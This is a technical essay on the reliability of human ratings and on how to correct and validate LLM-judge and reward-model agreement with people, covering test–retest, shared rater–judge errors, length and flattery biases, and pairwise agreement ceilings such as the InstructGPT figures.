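To estimate test–retest reliability, raters must judge the same items twice, and their second answers are rarely independent of their first. Cohen (2017), in *Estimating the Intra-Rater Reliability of Essay Raters*, gives this and cost as the two reasons why testing programmes seldom do it. He cites a review of 75 studies, of which only seven reported how consistent raters were with themselves.

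Suppose the rater in the example remembers a third of her answers and repeats them. Her test–retest correlation rises from 0.7 to 0.8, and the judge's corrected correlation with her stable opinion falls from 0.50 to 0.47. With a longer gap between sessions, she remembers fewer answers, but her opinions have more time to change. If half the variance in her taste comes from preferences that have changed by the second session, the test–retest correlation is 0.6 and the corrected value is 0.54. That value would be right for the part of her opinion that lasts, but too high for the opinion she held on the day she labelled the items. The length of the gap therefore helps define the target, and researchers should choose it based on how the judge will be used.

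Some judgements can be made by only one person, so their reliability has to be measured by retesting that person. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tests whether people like a chatbot's answers better when it uses memories about them. The 87 participants compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair came from a model with access to memories about the participant, and the other came from the same model without them. A second rater could not say which answer the participant would prefer, so the study had ten participants return after three days and repeat 75 comparisons with their earlier choices hidden.

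| First choice | Preferred the same answer again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

This measure counts a move from "slightly better" to "about the same" as inconsistent, so some of the 24 failures may be small shifts rather than reversals. Even so, in about a quarter of the comparisons where people had called one answer much better, they did not prefer it three days later. Strong preferences appear steadier than weak ones, as one would expect, but the numbers are small. If the comparisons were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 41% to 74% for slight preferences and 60% to 84% for strong ones. Only ten people made the comparisons, so they are not quite independent and the real uncertainty is larger. The study nevertheless dropped the weak preferences from its reward model's data because of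 this difference.

That reward model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences, which the paper describes as approaching the retest figure of 73.9%. Retest agreement is the right kind of comparison here, but like agreement between two raters, it isn't the upper limit on accuracy, because a perfect predictor would have no noise of its own. The researchers tested the reward model on people whose choices were not in its training data, so its predictions can reflect a person's taste only as far as her memories and the two answers reveal it.

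The same study includes a disagreement that no amount of random rater error could explain. A language-model judge chose the answer with memories in 67.2% of comparisons and a pretrained reward model chose it in 81.1%, but the participants chose it in 45.0%. Random errors by the participants would pull a figure of 67% towards 50%, but not below it.

### Ratings with no opinion behind them

Classical test theory assigns a true score to every item, even when the rater has no view of it. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their answers to the same questions at another time. Many seemed to have had no opinion and to have answered because someone asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some of the ratings used to train AI models also come from people who have no opinion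 about what they are rating.

In two public datasets, some people rated the same thing, or nearly the same thing, more than once. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot answers. In 136 of 683 near-duplicate pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The median annotator's rate was 56%, so the people who contributed many pairs must have been much steadier than the rest. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 240 of 673 (36%). This is not a retest figure, because the prompts in each pair were worded differently, and in four of the seven prompt pairs one prompt ought to have scored higher than the other.

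In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to an exchange in which the user writes "Hello" and the chatbot offers its help. Their mean, 53, would be the best available estimate of the annotator's true score for the exchange, but there seems to be little value in having a judge predict it.

Ghafouri and colleagues put 25 of the 44 cases in this class of non-attitudes. In another 14, they think the rater formed an opinion on the spot, based on what she happened to notice. For example, one annotator gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could be called balanced or evasive. An average makes more sense in such cases, since it reflects how much weight the person tends to give to each consideration. These shares don't show how common non-attitudes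 are in PRISM as a whole, because the 44 cases were selected only for being inconsistent. The sorting also depends on the researchers' view of which content could support an opinion.

A high test–retest correlation does not show what a rater has in mind either. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be very consistent, and so will one who always takes it to mean "supportive". When the variance is split into components, this difference is counted as personal taste. A developer might build a judge for each person if they really want different things, but should rewrite the instructions if people have only read them differently. The variances are the same in both cases, so the developer has to ask the raters which it is.

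In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half did, and filtering out the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this link between consistency and harm ratings may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Besides removing noise, such a filter replaces the average opinion of all the annotators with that of a stricter group, so a judge that matched the original pool perfectly would seem too lenient.

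### Three raters in place of a repeat

Cohen proposes a way to estimate one rater's reliability without asking her to read anything twice. If three raters all respond to the same true score, each pair correlates at the square root of the product of their reliabilities, as in Spearman's formula with a true correlation of 1. That gives three equations with three unknowns, and the solution for rater 1 is

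reliability of rater 1 = (r₁₂ × r₁₃) / r₂₃

where r₁₂ is the correlation between raters 1 and 2, and so on. Take the earlier pair of raters with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, and add a third with 0.50. The three correlations are 0.40, 0.63 and 0.32, and the formula gives 0.40 × 0.63 / 0.32, or 0.80 before rounding, for the first of them. With only two raters, the correlation of 0.40 could not have revealed which one was better. Averaging a rater's correlations with her colleagues does not solve this, because it makes good raters look worse than they are and bad raters look better.

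Cohen simulated 15 raters scoring 500 essays and recovered their reliabilities to within about 0.03. He then applied the method to 13 trained raters who all marked the same 250 essays from Israel's university entrance test. Their estimated reliabilities ranged from 0.37 to 0.70, while each rater's average correlation with the others ranged only from 0.45 to 0.61. If a judge correlated at 0.42 with the least reliable rater, the corrected correlation would be 0.69 using Cohen's estimate and 0.63 using the average correlation.

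Cohen calls the result intra-rater reliability, meaning a rater's consistency with herself. In the running example, each pair of raters correlates at 0.5, so the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.5, although each rater's test–retest reliability is 0.7. The formula gives too low a value because it assumes that raters have no lasting differences in taste. Cohen acknowledges that the estimates are too low when raters have different ideas of a good essay, and his data suggest that his raters did. A principal component analysis found at least two dimensions in their correlations, where the method needs one, and after correction the raters fell into two clusters plus one person who fitted neither.

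He also checked his estimates against each rater's correlation with the average of all 13, and the two methods agreed to within about 0.01. This confirms that the formula measures how closely a rater follows the group, so its result is a good divisor when a developer has one rater's labels and wants to know how well a judge tracks the pool's opinion. Finding out how well the judge tracks the rater's own stable opinion still requires asking her to rate the same items again.

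### Is a supervisor's view of an employee an error?

Industrial psychologists argued about the same choice long before anyone used a language model as a judge. They check hiring tests by correlating the scores with supervisors' later ratings of the people hired, and they correct for noise in those ratings. A 1996 meta-analysis, *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, found a correlation of 0.52 between two supervisors' overall ratings of the same employee. It also found that supervisors agreed with each other less than they agreed with themselves on every dimension of performance. If a test correlates with the ratings at 0.25, correcting with a reliability of 0.52 means dividing by √0.52, which gives 0.35. With a reliability of 0.80, the corrected value would be 0.28.

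Murphy and DeShon (2000), in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*, objected to the use of 0.52 because supervisors differ systematically, and systematic differences are not random error. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, give the example of two supervisors, one who sees an employee deal with clients and one who sees her manage logistics. If she is good at one and poor at the other, both supervisors can be right. Each would give the same rating next month, and their disagreement contains information about her work. Murphy and DeShon add that a correlation between raters can also overestimate reliability. Two supervisors who have heard the same gossip might agree about an employee whose work neither has watched closely. They recommended generalizability theory,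 which can estimate the effects of raters separately.

Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones (2000) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability*, which accused the critics of confusing the two. Reliability concerns whether an equivalent measurement would give the same result, and validity concerns whether the result means what one thinks it means. A company that could have assigned the employee to either supervisor does not want a test that predicts only one supervisor's opinion. The equivalent measurement is therefore a rating by the other supervisor, and any part of the first rating that does not carry over to it is error, however stable. They also denied that classical theory can deal only with momentary randomness. They argued that if a difference could be called error only after its cause was explained, no measurement model would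 be usable anywhere in psychology, a conclusion they called "nihilistic".

Murphy and DeShon responded in *Progress in psychometrics* (2000) that the reply relied on outdated assumptions, in particular that different raters are interchangeable versions of one test. They argued that a measurement model should fit what is known about how people rate.

In the running example, both sides could accept the shares of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 and still disagree about where the 0.2 belongs. For a test meant to predict performance under any supervisor, Schmidt and colleagues seem to have the stronger case for counting it as error. Even the example of clients and logistics can support them. If the company cares about the employee's work as a whole, a supervisor who sees only her client meetings reports accurately on part of it, and the gap between that part and the whole is an error in measuring the whole.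 This assumes that the average over supervisors weights the parts of the job as the company would, which the correlations don't guarantee. But Murphy and DeShon are right that the 0.2 is not random, and it counts as part of the truth when the goal is to predict what a particular supervisor thinks.

Jackson and colleagues later analysed ratings of 392 managers by 244 supervisors. For scores on single dimensions of performance, such as teamwork, not averaged over supervisors, 29% of the variance came from general differences between the managers and 70% from effects that involved the supervisors. For overall scores, each averaged over about two supervisors, each source accounted for roughly half. Depending on the level of averaging, supervisors' particular views of particular managers accounted for 26 to 34% of the variance and differences in severity for 17 to 22%. The ratings came from one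 evaluation period, so the analysis can't separate a supervisor's passing mood from her lasting view.

If all the supervisor variance is error, the reliability of the overall scores is about 0.50. Jackson and colleagues then calculated what would happen if a bit over a third of the systematic part were valid. They took that fraction from assessment centres, where trained assessors watch candidates in several exercises and can see real differences between them. Counting that share as valid would raise the reliability of the overall scores to roughly two-thirds. The calculation shows how much reliability depends on whether supervisor variance is counted as error, but the fraction comes from a different setting. The calculation also treats part of the variance in supervisors' severity as valid, which is harder to defend because severity may not be information about a manager unless the stricter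 supervisors happened to have the weaker teams.

The 0.52 has not held up as a general figure either. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) covers 132 samples and finds an overall reliability of 0.65, with 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other employees. It advises against using any overall average and recommends reliabilities from the same kind of job or from the study at hand. The same caution applies to taking the reliability of "human ratings of helpfulness" from another dataset.

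Groups of people in different positions may also hold different opinions. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* analysed ratings by people at different levels of an organization. The raters' position explained much more of the variance than researchers had believed, and general performance explained much less. The same issue could arise with AI if a developer validated a judge against crowd workers and then used it in place of experts.

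Spearman's formula can test whether two groups share an opinion. Suppose the within-group reliability of ratings is 0.5 for crowd workers and 0.7 for experts. If both groups hold the same opinion on average, a crowd worker's ratings should correlate with an expert's at √(0.5 × 0.7) = 0.59. If they correlate at only 0.41, the corrected correlation between the groups is 0.69, and averaging over more crowd workers will not reproduce the experts' opinion. Better instructions might bring the groups closer together. *On putting the horse (raters and criteria) before the cart* (2024) recommends starting with rater training based on well-developed standards, because error estimates alone do not guarantee good ratings.

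### Items with more than one reasonable rating

Every target so far assumes that a rater has one answer to give. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) consider items for which a rater finds several answers reasonable. For example, whether a sarcastic comment is toxic may depend on who wrote it and to whom, which the rater may not be able to tell. If the form offers only "yes" and "no", she has to pick one. Guerdan and colleagues call this forced choice and contrast it with a response set, where she marks every answer that could reasonably apply.

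Imagine two comments that half the raters call toxic. Half the raters of the first comment are sure it is toxic, and the other half are sure it is not. All the raters of the second comment find both answers reasonable and pick one at random. A retest would distinguish the two comments, since raters would repeat their answers to the first but often change their answers to the second. But if each rater instead resolves doubt by habit, such as by answering "no" whenever she is unsure, she will repeat her answer to the second comment too, and the retest won't show whether she was sure.

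Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine how common each response set is only if the task has a separate option for every possible set. With two options, there are three possible sets ("yes" only, "no" only, or both). Their proportions sum to one, so two are unknown, but the forced choices supply only one number, the share of raters who answered "yes". Infinitely many combinations of proportions fit that number, and collecting more forced choices only makes it more precise. Adding a "maybe" option, with instructions to choose it when both answers are reasonable, supplies the second number.

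Asking raters to choose one label, rather than mark every label they find reasonable, can change practical decisions. Suppose 40% of raters call a comment toxic when they have to choose, and 30% of those who answered "no" would have marked "yes" as reasonable too. Then 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 58% of raters consider "toxic" a reasonable label. A filter that removes comments when at least half the raters find that label reasonable should remove this one, but a filter that applies the same threshold to the forced choices would keep it.

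Guerdan and colleagues tested the consequences on 11 rating tasks, with eight commercial language models as judges answering in both formats. The models differed widely in how they resolved doubts. In a task about the fluency of summaries, the probability that a judge would accept the favourable label after rejecting it under forced choice ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. The human datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers assumed a range of values for people, based on the models' answers. In one toxicity example, the judge that best matched the modelled human response sets, Mistral Small, ranked seventh out of eight when compared on forced choices. The top judge under forced choice, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made filtering decisions that were 30% less consistent with the human ones. These models are old now, and the ranking depends on how people would have filled in the response sets,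 but a difference in how people and judges break ties is enough to produce such a reversal.

Correction for attenuation would not reveal the problem. The true score of a yes/no item is the share of "yes" answers over endless repetitions, which is 0.40 for the comment above. Suppose a judge answers "yes" exactly as often as people do on every comment, so its true-score correlation with them is 1. As before, people would accept "yes" in 30% of the cases where they answered "no", but the judge never would. People then consider the toxic label reasonable more than half the time once 29% of their forced answers are "yes", while the judge's threshold is 50%, so the two would make different decisions about every comment in between. Using response sets would not change the correlation either, because with a constant 30%, the share of cases in which people accept "yes" rises linearly with the judge's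 share, which leaves the correlation at 1.

A true score of 0.40 can mean that 40% of people are convinced, or that nobody is convinced but people lean towards "no" when pressed. A developer who needs to know which has to collect ratings that distinguish the two. In experiments by Guerdan and colleagues, only 100 pairs of ratings in both formats were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets.

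## Errors that raters and judges share

Everything so far has assumed that errors are independent. In practice, a rater and a judge can both score an answer too highly because it is padded, two raters can persuade each other to give the same mark, and a rater who has seen the judge's score may adopt it.

### The formula with the errors left in

Write ρX for the reliability of the human ratings and ρJ for that of the judge, so that errors make up shares of 1 − ρX and 1 − ρJ of their variances. Suppose that the human error E is related to the judge's run-to-run noise F, and that everything else behaves as before. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations now leaves two terms:

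r(X, J) = r(T, S) × √(ρX × ρJ) + r(E, F) × √[(1 − ρX) × (1 − ρJ)]

If human reliability is 0.5, judge reliability is 0.9, the true-score correlation is 0.60 and the error correlation is 0.3, the true scores contribute 0.40 to the observed correlation and the errors contribute 0.07, for a total of 0.47. Dividing by √(0.5 × 0.9) = 0.67 gives a corrected correlation of 0.70. This is 0.10 too high because the division should apply only to the 0.40 but also enlarges the 0.07.

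Human error can also be related to the judge's stable score S, which is worse. Nimon, Zientek and Henson (2012), in *The assumption of a reliable instrument and other pitfalls to avoid*, set out the full formula, which Charles published in 2005. After division by √(ρX × ρJ), it becomes

corrected correlation = r(T, S) + r(E, S) × √[(1 − ρX) / ρX] + r(T, F) × √[(1 − ρJ) / ρJ] + r(E, F) × √[(1 − ρX) × (1 − ρJ) / (ρX × ρJ)]

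In the example, the multipliers on r(T, F) and r(E, F) are both 0.33 because a steady judge's scores contain little noise. The multiplier on r(E, S) is 1. If human errors correlate at 0.3 with the judge's stable scores, the corrected correlation is 0.90 when the truth is 0.60. With a human reliability of 0.8, that multiplier would be 0.5 and the corrected correlation 0.75. Shared errors therefore distort the corrected correlation most when the human ratings are noisy, which is also when people most want to correct for noise.

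In an example with real data, Nimon and colleagues treated the average SAT reading and writing scores of 13 US states in 2011 as observed scores, and each state's average over several years as its true score. The true scores correlated at 0.91 and the observed scores at 0.90, but Spearman's formula gave 1.33, because a state's error in one subject was related to both its error and its true score in the other. The 1.33 is clearly wrong because a correlation cannot exceed 1, but the 0.90 in the judge example would not look suspicious.

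The extra terms can also be negative. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that error can inflate or deflate a correlation, depending on the kind of error. If the rater who labelled the sample dislikes bullet points more than other raters do, and the judge likes them, the corrected correlation will be too low.

Whether a shared mistake counts as error depends on the definition of the true score. Suppose a rater scores a padded answer two points too high. If any new rater with the same instructions would do the same, the two points are part of the true score. The corrected correlation may then be accurate, but it describes agreement with a biased opinion. If instead a colleague persuaded her to add the points, the two raters' errors are correlated, so the reliability estimate is too high, which makes the corrected correlation too low. If she added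 them because she had seen the judge's high score, the corrected correlation is too high.

### A liking for length that everyone has

Imagine that 80% of the variance in the pool's true scores comes from the quality a developer cares about and 20% from length, and that the two are unrelated. Here are three judges without any random noise:

| What the judge scores | Correlation with the pool's true score | Correlation with quality |
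|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Quality and length, weighted as the raters weight them | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Length only | 0.45 | 0.00 |

The corrected correlation estimates the middle column, so it puts the biased judge ahead of the unbiased one. Even a word counter gets 0.45.

In real data, people somewhat favor longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a language model told to prefer longer answers reproduces 57.1% of people's choices in Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers, and 57.7% of those in PRISM, compared with 50% for random guessing.

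It is harder to say how much of this is bias. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which tries to remove the effect of length, concedes that people often want detail, which takes more words. *Reward Bias Substitution* also describes methods that made reward models less sensitive to length, but lowered their overall accuracy and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. A developer can't tell from that drop in accuracy alone whether she has removed a bias the raters share or something they were right to value.

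*One Bias After Another* (2026) sets the narrower target that wordiness alone should never make a reward model prefer a wrong answer. This seems the right target where correct answers exist. The paper uses school mathematics questions because their answers can be padded or compressed without becoming wrong. In this test, a reward model built on DeBERTa rewarded wordiness, while some of the best current reward models had overcorrected and penalized it.

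For questions without a correct answer, researchers can change one feature of an answer and ask new people to choose between the versions. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to add one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The model then rewrote them again without the feature, so that both versions were model rewrites. For each feature, three people voted on each of 100 pairs.

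Reward models contradicted the human majority on more than half the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for list formatting. Language-model judges picked the flattering version 75 to 85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time. Some of these contradictions must come from noise, since a majority of three votes is not very reliable. Still, validating a judge against human votes in the ordinary way would probably lower its score for preferring vagueness but raise it for preferring lists, because people like lists too. The votes can't show whether the versions with lists were better.

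Another test needs no new votes. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) splits the test items by whether the preferred answer is the longer one and compares the judge's accuracy on the two halves. It does the same for informativeness, since judges of answers about images may favour the more informative answer even when the image contradicts it. In one benchmark, informativeness was misleading in 32% of items, and the judges' overall accuracy was above 65%. Raising that share to 50% reduced accuracy to only slightly above chance. A judge would produce figures like these if it were right on 88% of the items where informativeness helps and 16% of those where it misleads. The test works only if the labels do not have the same bias as the judge.

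Researchers can avoid relying on labels by deliberately building quality differences into the answers. For *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers recovered the intended order with an average rank correlation of 0.908 per task when they compared answers in pairs, but only 0.150 when they scored them against a rubric. Automated graders showed the same pattern, so a grader and a lawyer who both use the rubric could agree while both missing most of the intended difference. However, if the better answers are also longer, a judge that simply picks the longer answer will pass this check.

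Position bias is easier to deal with. If all the raters and the judge see the same answer first, any preference for the first answer is part of the true score, because the fixed order is part of the rating procedure. Randomizing the order separately for each rater and each run of the judge turns the preference into noise that averages out. In *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, GPT-4o tended to prefer the later answer, but people had no significant preference, so they didn't share this bias. Both preferred longer answers when the difference in length was moderate.

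Stanford AIMS Lab points out that position bias may not show up in a judge's overall accuracy if the better answer comes first in half the pairs, since the bias then helps as often as it hurts. That is roughly true of a weak bias, but a judge that always picked the first answer would be right only half the time. Running every pair in both orders reveals the bias whether it is weak or strong.

A regression can test several suspected biases together. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) models each score as a function of who graded it, which item it was and how long the answer was. Adding a term for the interaction between grader and length would show whether the judge rewards length more than human raters do. If the judge and the raters reward length equally, the regression shows a general effect of length but not whether that effect is a mistake. The paper demonstrates the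 method on simulated data.

### Judges that agree with each other

High reliability does not show validity, because two raters who make the same mistake agree just as well as two who are both right. The same is true of automated judges. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), for example, three examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers to questions in the style of the Thai bar exam. All of them had the official grading rules and a model answer. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for a panel of three leading models.

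On two of the three questions, the models agreed with one another only as much as the examiners did, with an alpha of 0.75 for both groups. The models' higher overall agreement came entirely from the third question. Some candidates had reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the grading rules do not cover this case. One examiner gave such answers 1 or 2 points out of 10, and the other two gave 6 to 8. Of the 26 models, 22 gave marks in or near the 6 to 8 range, and none consistently gave 1 or 2.

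If the Bar Council adopted the strict reading, the panel's alpha would still be 0.77, but its marks for those answers would be wrong. Only three answers raised the problem and only one examiner took the strict view, so the study cannot show how often models miss a minority reading. But Akarajaradwong and colleagues are right that a developer who picks the judge that agrees most with the examiners will get one that follows the majority's reading.

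Repeating a judge's runs doesn't help with this either. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that averaging repeated calls made essay scores more consistent, but on most essay sets they were still less accurate than a second trained rater's. Its 12 judges had correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 with human scores, yet the harshest and the most lenient were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. Correcting the correlations wouldn't reveal that gap, because constant differences between scores don't affect correlation.

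### Raters who influence each other

In the earlier example, the judge's correlation of 0.42 with one rater corrects to 0.59 with the pool's opinion, given an inter-rater reliability of 0.5. A researcher might estimate that reliability by correlating two raters who discussed each item before scoring it. If the discussion makes their errors correlate at 0.6, their ratings correlate at 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. Using 0.8 as the reliability gives a corrected correlation of 0.42 / √0.8 = 0.47, which understates the judge's agreement with the pool.

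Averaging the ratings of more raters from the same discussion doesn't remove the error they share. The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that this error shrinks as raters are added, so it overstates the reliability of the average by just enough to keep the corrected figure at 0.47.

Noise ceilings that assume independent errors, such as Uto's for essay scoring, have the same problem. His figures for the ELLIPSE data imply a reliability of about 0.50 for one marker. If a fifth of that were error the markers share, the reliability would be 0.40, and the ceiling for the two markers' average would fall from 0.82 to 0.73. The stronger model's 0.685 would then be about 0.05 below the ceiling rather than 0.13.

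Raters' errors can be related even if the raters never talk to each other. If they all grade essays in the same order, they may all give a low mark to an average essay that follows a brilliant one. Nimon and colleagues mention measurement on the same occasion as a common source of related errors. Each rater should therefore get a separate random order.

A researcher can detect influence between raters by splitting them into groups that have no contact and comparing correlations within and between groups. In the example, raters from the same group would correlate at 0.8 and raters from different groups at 0.5, and the formula should use 0.5. Where discussion is unavoidable, raters can record a score before it starts. But if the judge is to replace a panel that always confers, the rating is the panel's verdict, and the matching reliability is the correlation between the verdicts of two panels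 that have had no contact with each other.

One supervisor's remark to one group of raters makes their errors correlate. The remark is not part of the rating procedure, unlike instructions that every future rater will get.

Suggestions from a model can also make raters agree. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowd workers label the themes in 200 excerpts from community conversations about COVID-19, with five workers for each excerpt. Some worked unaided and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4. Without suggestions, 8% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen were applied by all five workers. When the form highlighted those labels in advance, the share was 38%. Reliability calculated from the aided workers would be a misleading measure of how well people agree on their own.

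### Raters who have seen the judge's score

The suggestions raised the model's apparent accuracy even more. Schroeder and colleagues measured it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrong and missed labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the majority vote of unaided workers and 0.79 against workers who had seen its suggestions in a line of text. When they repeated the experiment with suggestions from a Llama model, that model's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

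Workers seem to have moved towards whichever model's suggestions they saw, though some of the gain in agreement may come from better labelling. The two models agreed with each other at only 0.62, but each reached 0.79 against workers who had seen its labels. Unaided workers found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts, while those who had seen GPT-4's suggestions found it in 19. Specialists might be harder to sway than crowd workers, but the experiment did not test this.

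To see what this does to the correction, suppose that each rater moves 30% of the way from her own rating to the judge's score, and that both use the scale with the same spread:

| | Blind ratings | Ratings after seeing the judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and one rater | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Two raters with each other | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Corrected correlation | 0.59 | 0.83 |

The judge is the same in both columns. The raters also agree with each other more, which makes the divisor larger and limits the rise in the corrected figure. A researcher who used the reliability of 0.50 from an earlier blind study would get 0.68 / √0.5 = 0.97 and conclude that the judge was almost perfect.

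In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a language model's sentiment and emotion labels for 40 fragments of text and corrected the ones they disagreed with. Agreement between the annotators and agreement with the model were both 70 to 80%. Because both annotators saw the model's labels, these similar figures are not good evidence that the model is as good as a person. The researchers then tried a round without the model's labels, but returned to the original procedure for another 160 fragments.

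Blind rating prevents the problem. If the labels already exist, a developer can have new raters label a random subset of the items blind and compare the judge's agreement with the old and new labels. She can also show some raters a deliberately altered score and measure how much their ratings shift toward it.

### Labels and raters from the training data

Because a reward model learns from labels that contain error, its scores can share errors with those labels even if no rater ever sees the scores. If the model memorized its training labels, it would correlate with them perfectly, and with a label reliability of 0.5 the corrected correlation would be 1.41.

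Partial memorization is harder to notice. Suppose the model's stable scores correlate at 0.60 with the true scores and at 0.3 with the errors in its training labels, as in the earlier example. The model will then correlate with those labels at 0.60, which corrects to 0.90. If new raters label the same items, their errors will be unrelated to the model's scores, so the model will correlate with the new labels at only 0.40, which corrects to the true value of 0.60. The difference between the uncorrected correlations, 0.60 and 0.40, is due to memorized error, provided that the old and new labels are equally reliable and come from the same kind of rater.

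Testing on new items removes the effect of memorized errors, but not of the training raters' personal tastes. If the model is meant to serve other people, the test should exclude both the training items and the training raters.

Bharadwaj and colleagues provide some evidence that this matters. In 2,500 comparisons from the data behind four reward models, annotators chose the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one answer used it, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used it. New people voted on the rewritten pairs, where having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choices but at −0.12 with people's. A test on held-out comparisons from the original annotators would probably have given the models credit for some preferences that the new voters did not have. Part of the gap may come from the rewriting, though, since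 people can reasonably dislike jargon added to a plain answer and still accept it in an answer that needs it.

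## Pairwise preferences and agreement rates

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs of answers, measuring how often it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. The result is an agreement rate, which papers often call accuracy. Spearman's formula was written for correlations, so it has to be adapted before it can be applied to a figure such as "72% accuracy". This is easy if every human label is equally likely to be wrong. But some pairs are much harder to judge than others, which can make the adapted formula very inaccurate.

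### If every label is equally likely to be wrong

Suppose that in every pair, most of the pool of raters would prefer the same answer, and call that the right choice. Each human label is wrong with the same probability e, and the errors are independent. Two people agree if both are right or both are wrong:

human agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

A perfect judge always makes the right choice, so it agrees with a label whenever the label is right. The ceiling is therefore 1 − e. A judge that makes the right choice with probability a also agrees with the label when both are wrong:

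observed agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

Solving for a gives the corrected accuracy:

a = (observed agreement − e) / (1 − 2e)

The error rate comes from the first equation:

e = [1 − √(2 × human agreement − 1)] / 2

If people agree with each other on 75% of pairs, e is 0.15 and the ceiling is 85%. A judge that agrees with the labels on 70% of pairs has a corrected accuracy of 78%.

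This is Spearman's formula in another form. Code a choice of the first answer as +1 and a choice of the second as −1, and randomize the order so that both codes are equally common. The codes then have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Multiplying two people's codes gives +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree, so

correlation = 2 × agreement − 1

Human agreement of 75% is a correlation of 0.50 between two people, which is the reliability of one label. In terms of the error rate, the reliability is (1 − 2e)², and its square root is 1 − 2e. The corrected accuracy can therefore be written as

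2a − 1 = (2 × observed agreement − 1) / √reliability

which is the single correction. The judge's 70% becomes a correlation of 0.40, division by √0.50 gives 0.57, and converting back gives 78% again.

Machine learning researchers have long used these assumptions. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, assumed a known rate of mislabelling and a classifier whose errors are independent of the labeler's. They also bounded the true error rate for cases where these errors are not independent.

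### The InstructGPT figures

InstructGPT was an early OpenAI language model trained on human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the contractors who labelled its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that the reward models predicted those contractors' preferences with 72.4% accuracy.

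The reward models disagreed with the human labels more than a quarter of the time, but some of that disagreement comes from errors in the labels. With human agreement of 72.6%, the reliability of a label is 0.45, e is 0.16 and the ceiling is 84%. The reward models' corrected accuracy is 83%, about the same as the 84% accuracy of one labeler under these assumptions.

Some of that accuracy may come from the reward models learning the labelers' personal tastes. Ouyang and colleagues checked this by splitting the labelers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. Accuracy fell to 69.6%, which corrects to 79%. They also hired a separate set of labelers, who produced no training data and agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. The labels in the five-group test came from the original labelers, so correcting the 69.6% with the new labelers' agreement rate, which gives 77%, would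 be a mistake.

All these corrections assume that the reward models' mistakes are unrelated to the labelers'. Without that assumption, the same figures narrow down a reward model's true accuracy much less. A reward model is wrong when it disagrees with a correct label or agrees with an incorrect one. If it disagrees with 27.6% of labels and 16.4% of labels are wrong, its true accuracy could be anything from 56% to 89%.

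### Some pairs have no right choice

The assumption of equal errors is also doubtful, because some pairs may have a plainly better answer while others are a matter of taste. *HREF* (2024) collected four labels per pair on how well models follow instructions, and one person's agreement with the others ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% depending on the kind of task. *HandWorldBench* (2026) compares automatic scores for generated videos of hands with people's choices between the videos. Agreement was 88.9% when the two videos' automatic scores were far apart but 73.7% when they were close.

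In an extreme case, everyone prefers the same answer in half of the pairs, and each person is equally likely to choose either answer in the other half. Two people agree on all of the clear pairs and on half of the others, so human agreement is 75%, as in the earlier example. However, even a perfect judge can't predict a person's choices on the unclear pairs any better than another person can.

| | Every label equally noisy | Half clear, half coin flips |
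|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two people | 75% | 75% |
| Ceiling for a judge | 85% | 75% |
| A judge observed at 70% is right on | 78% of all pairs | 90% of the pairs that have an answer |

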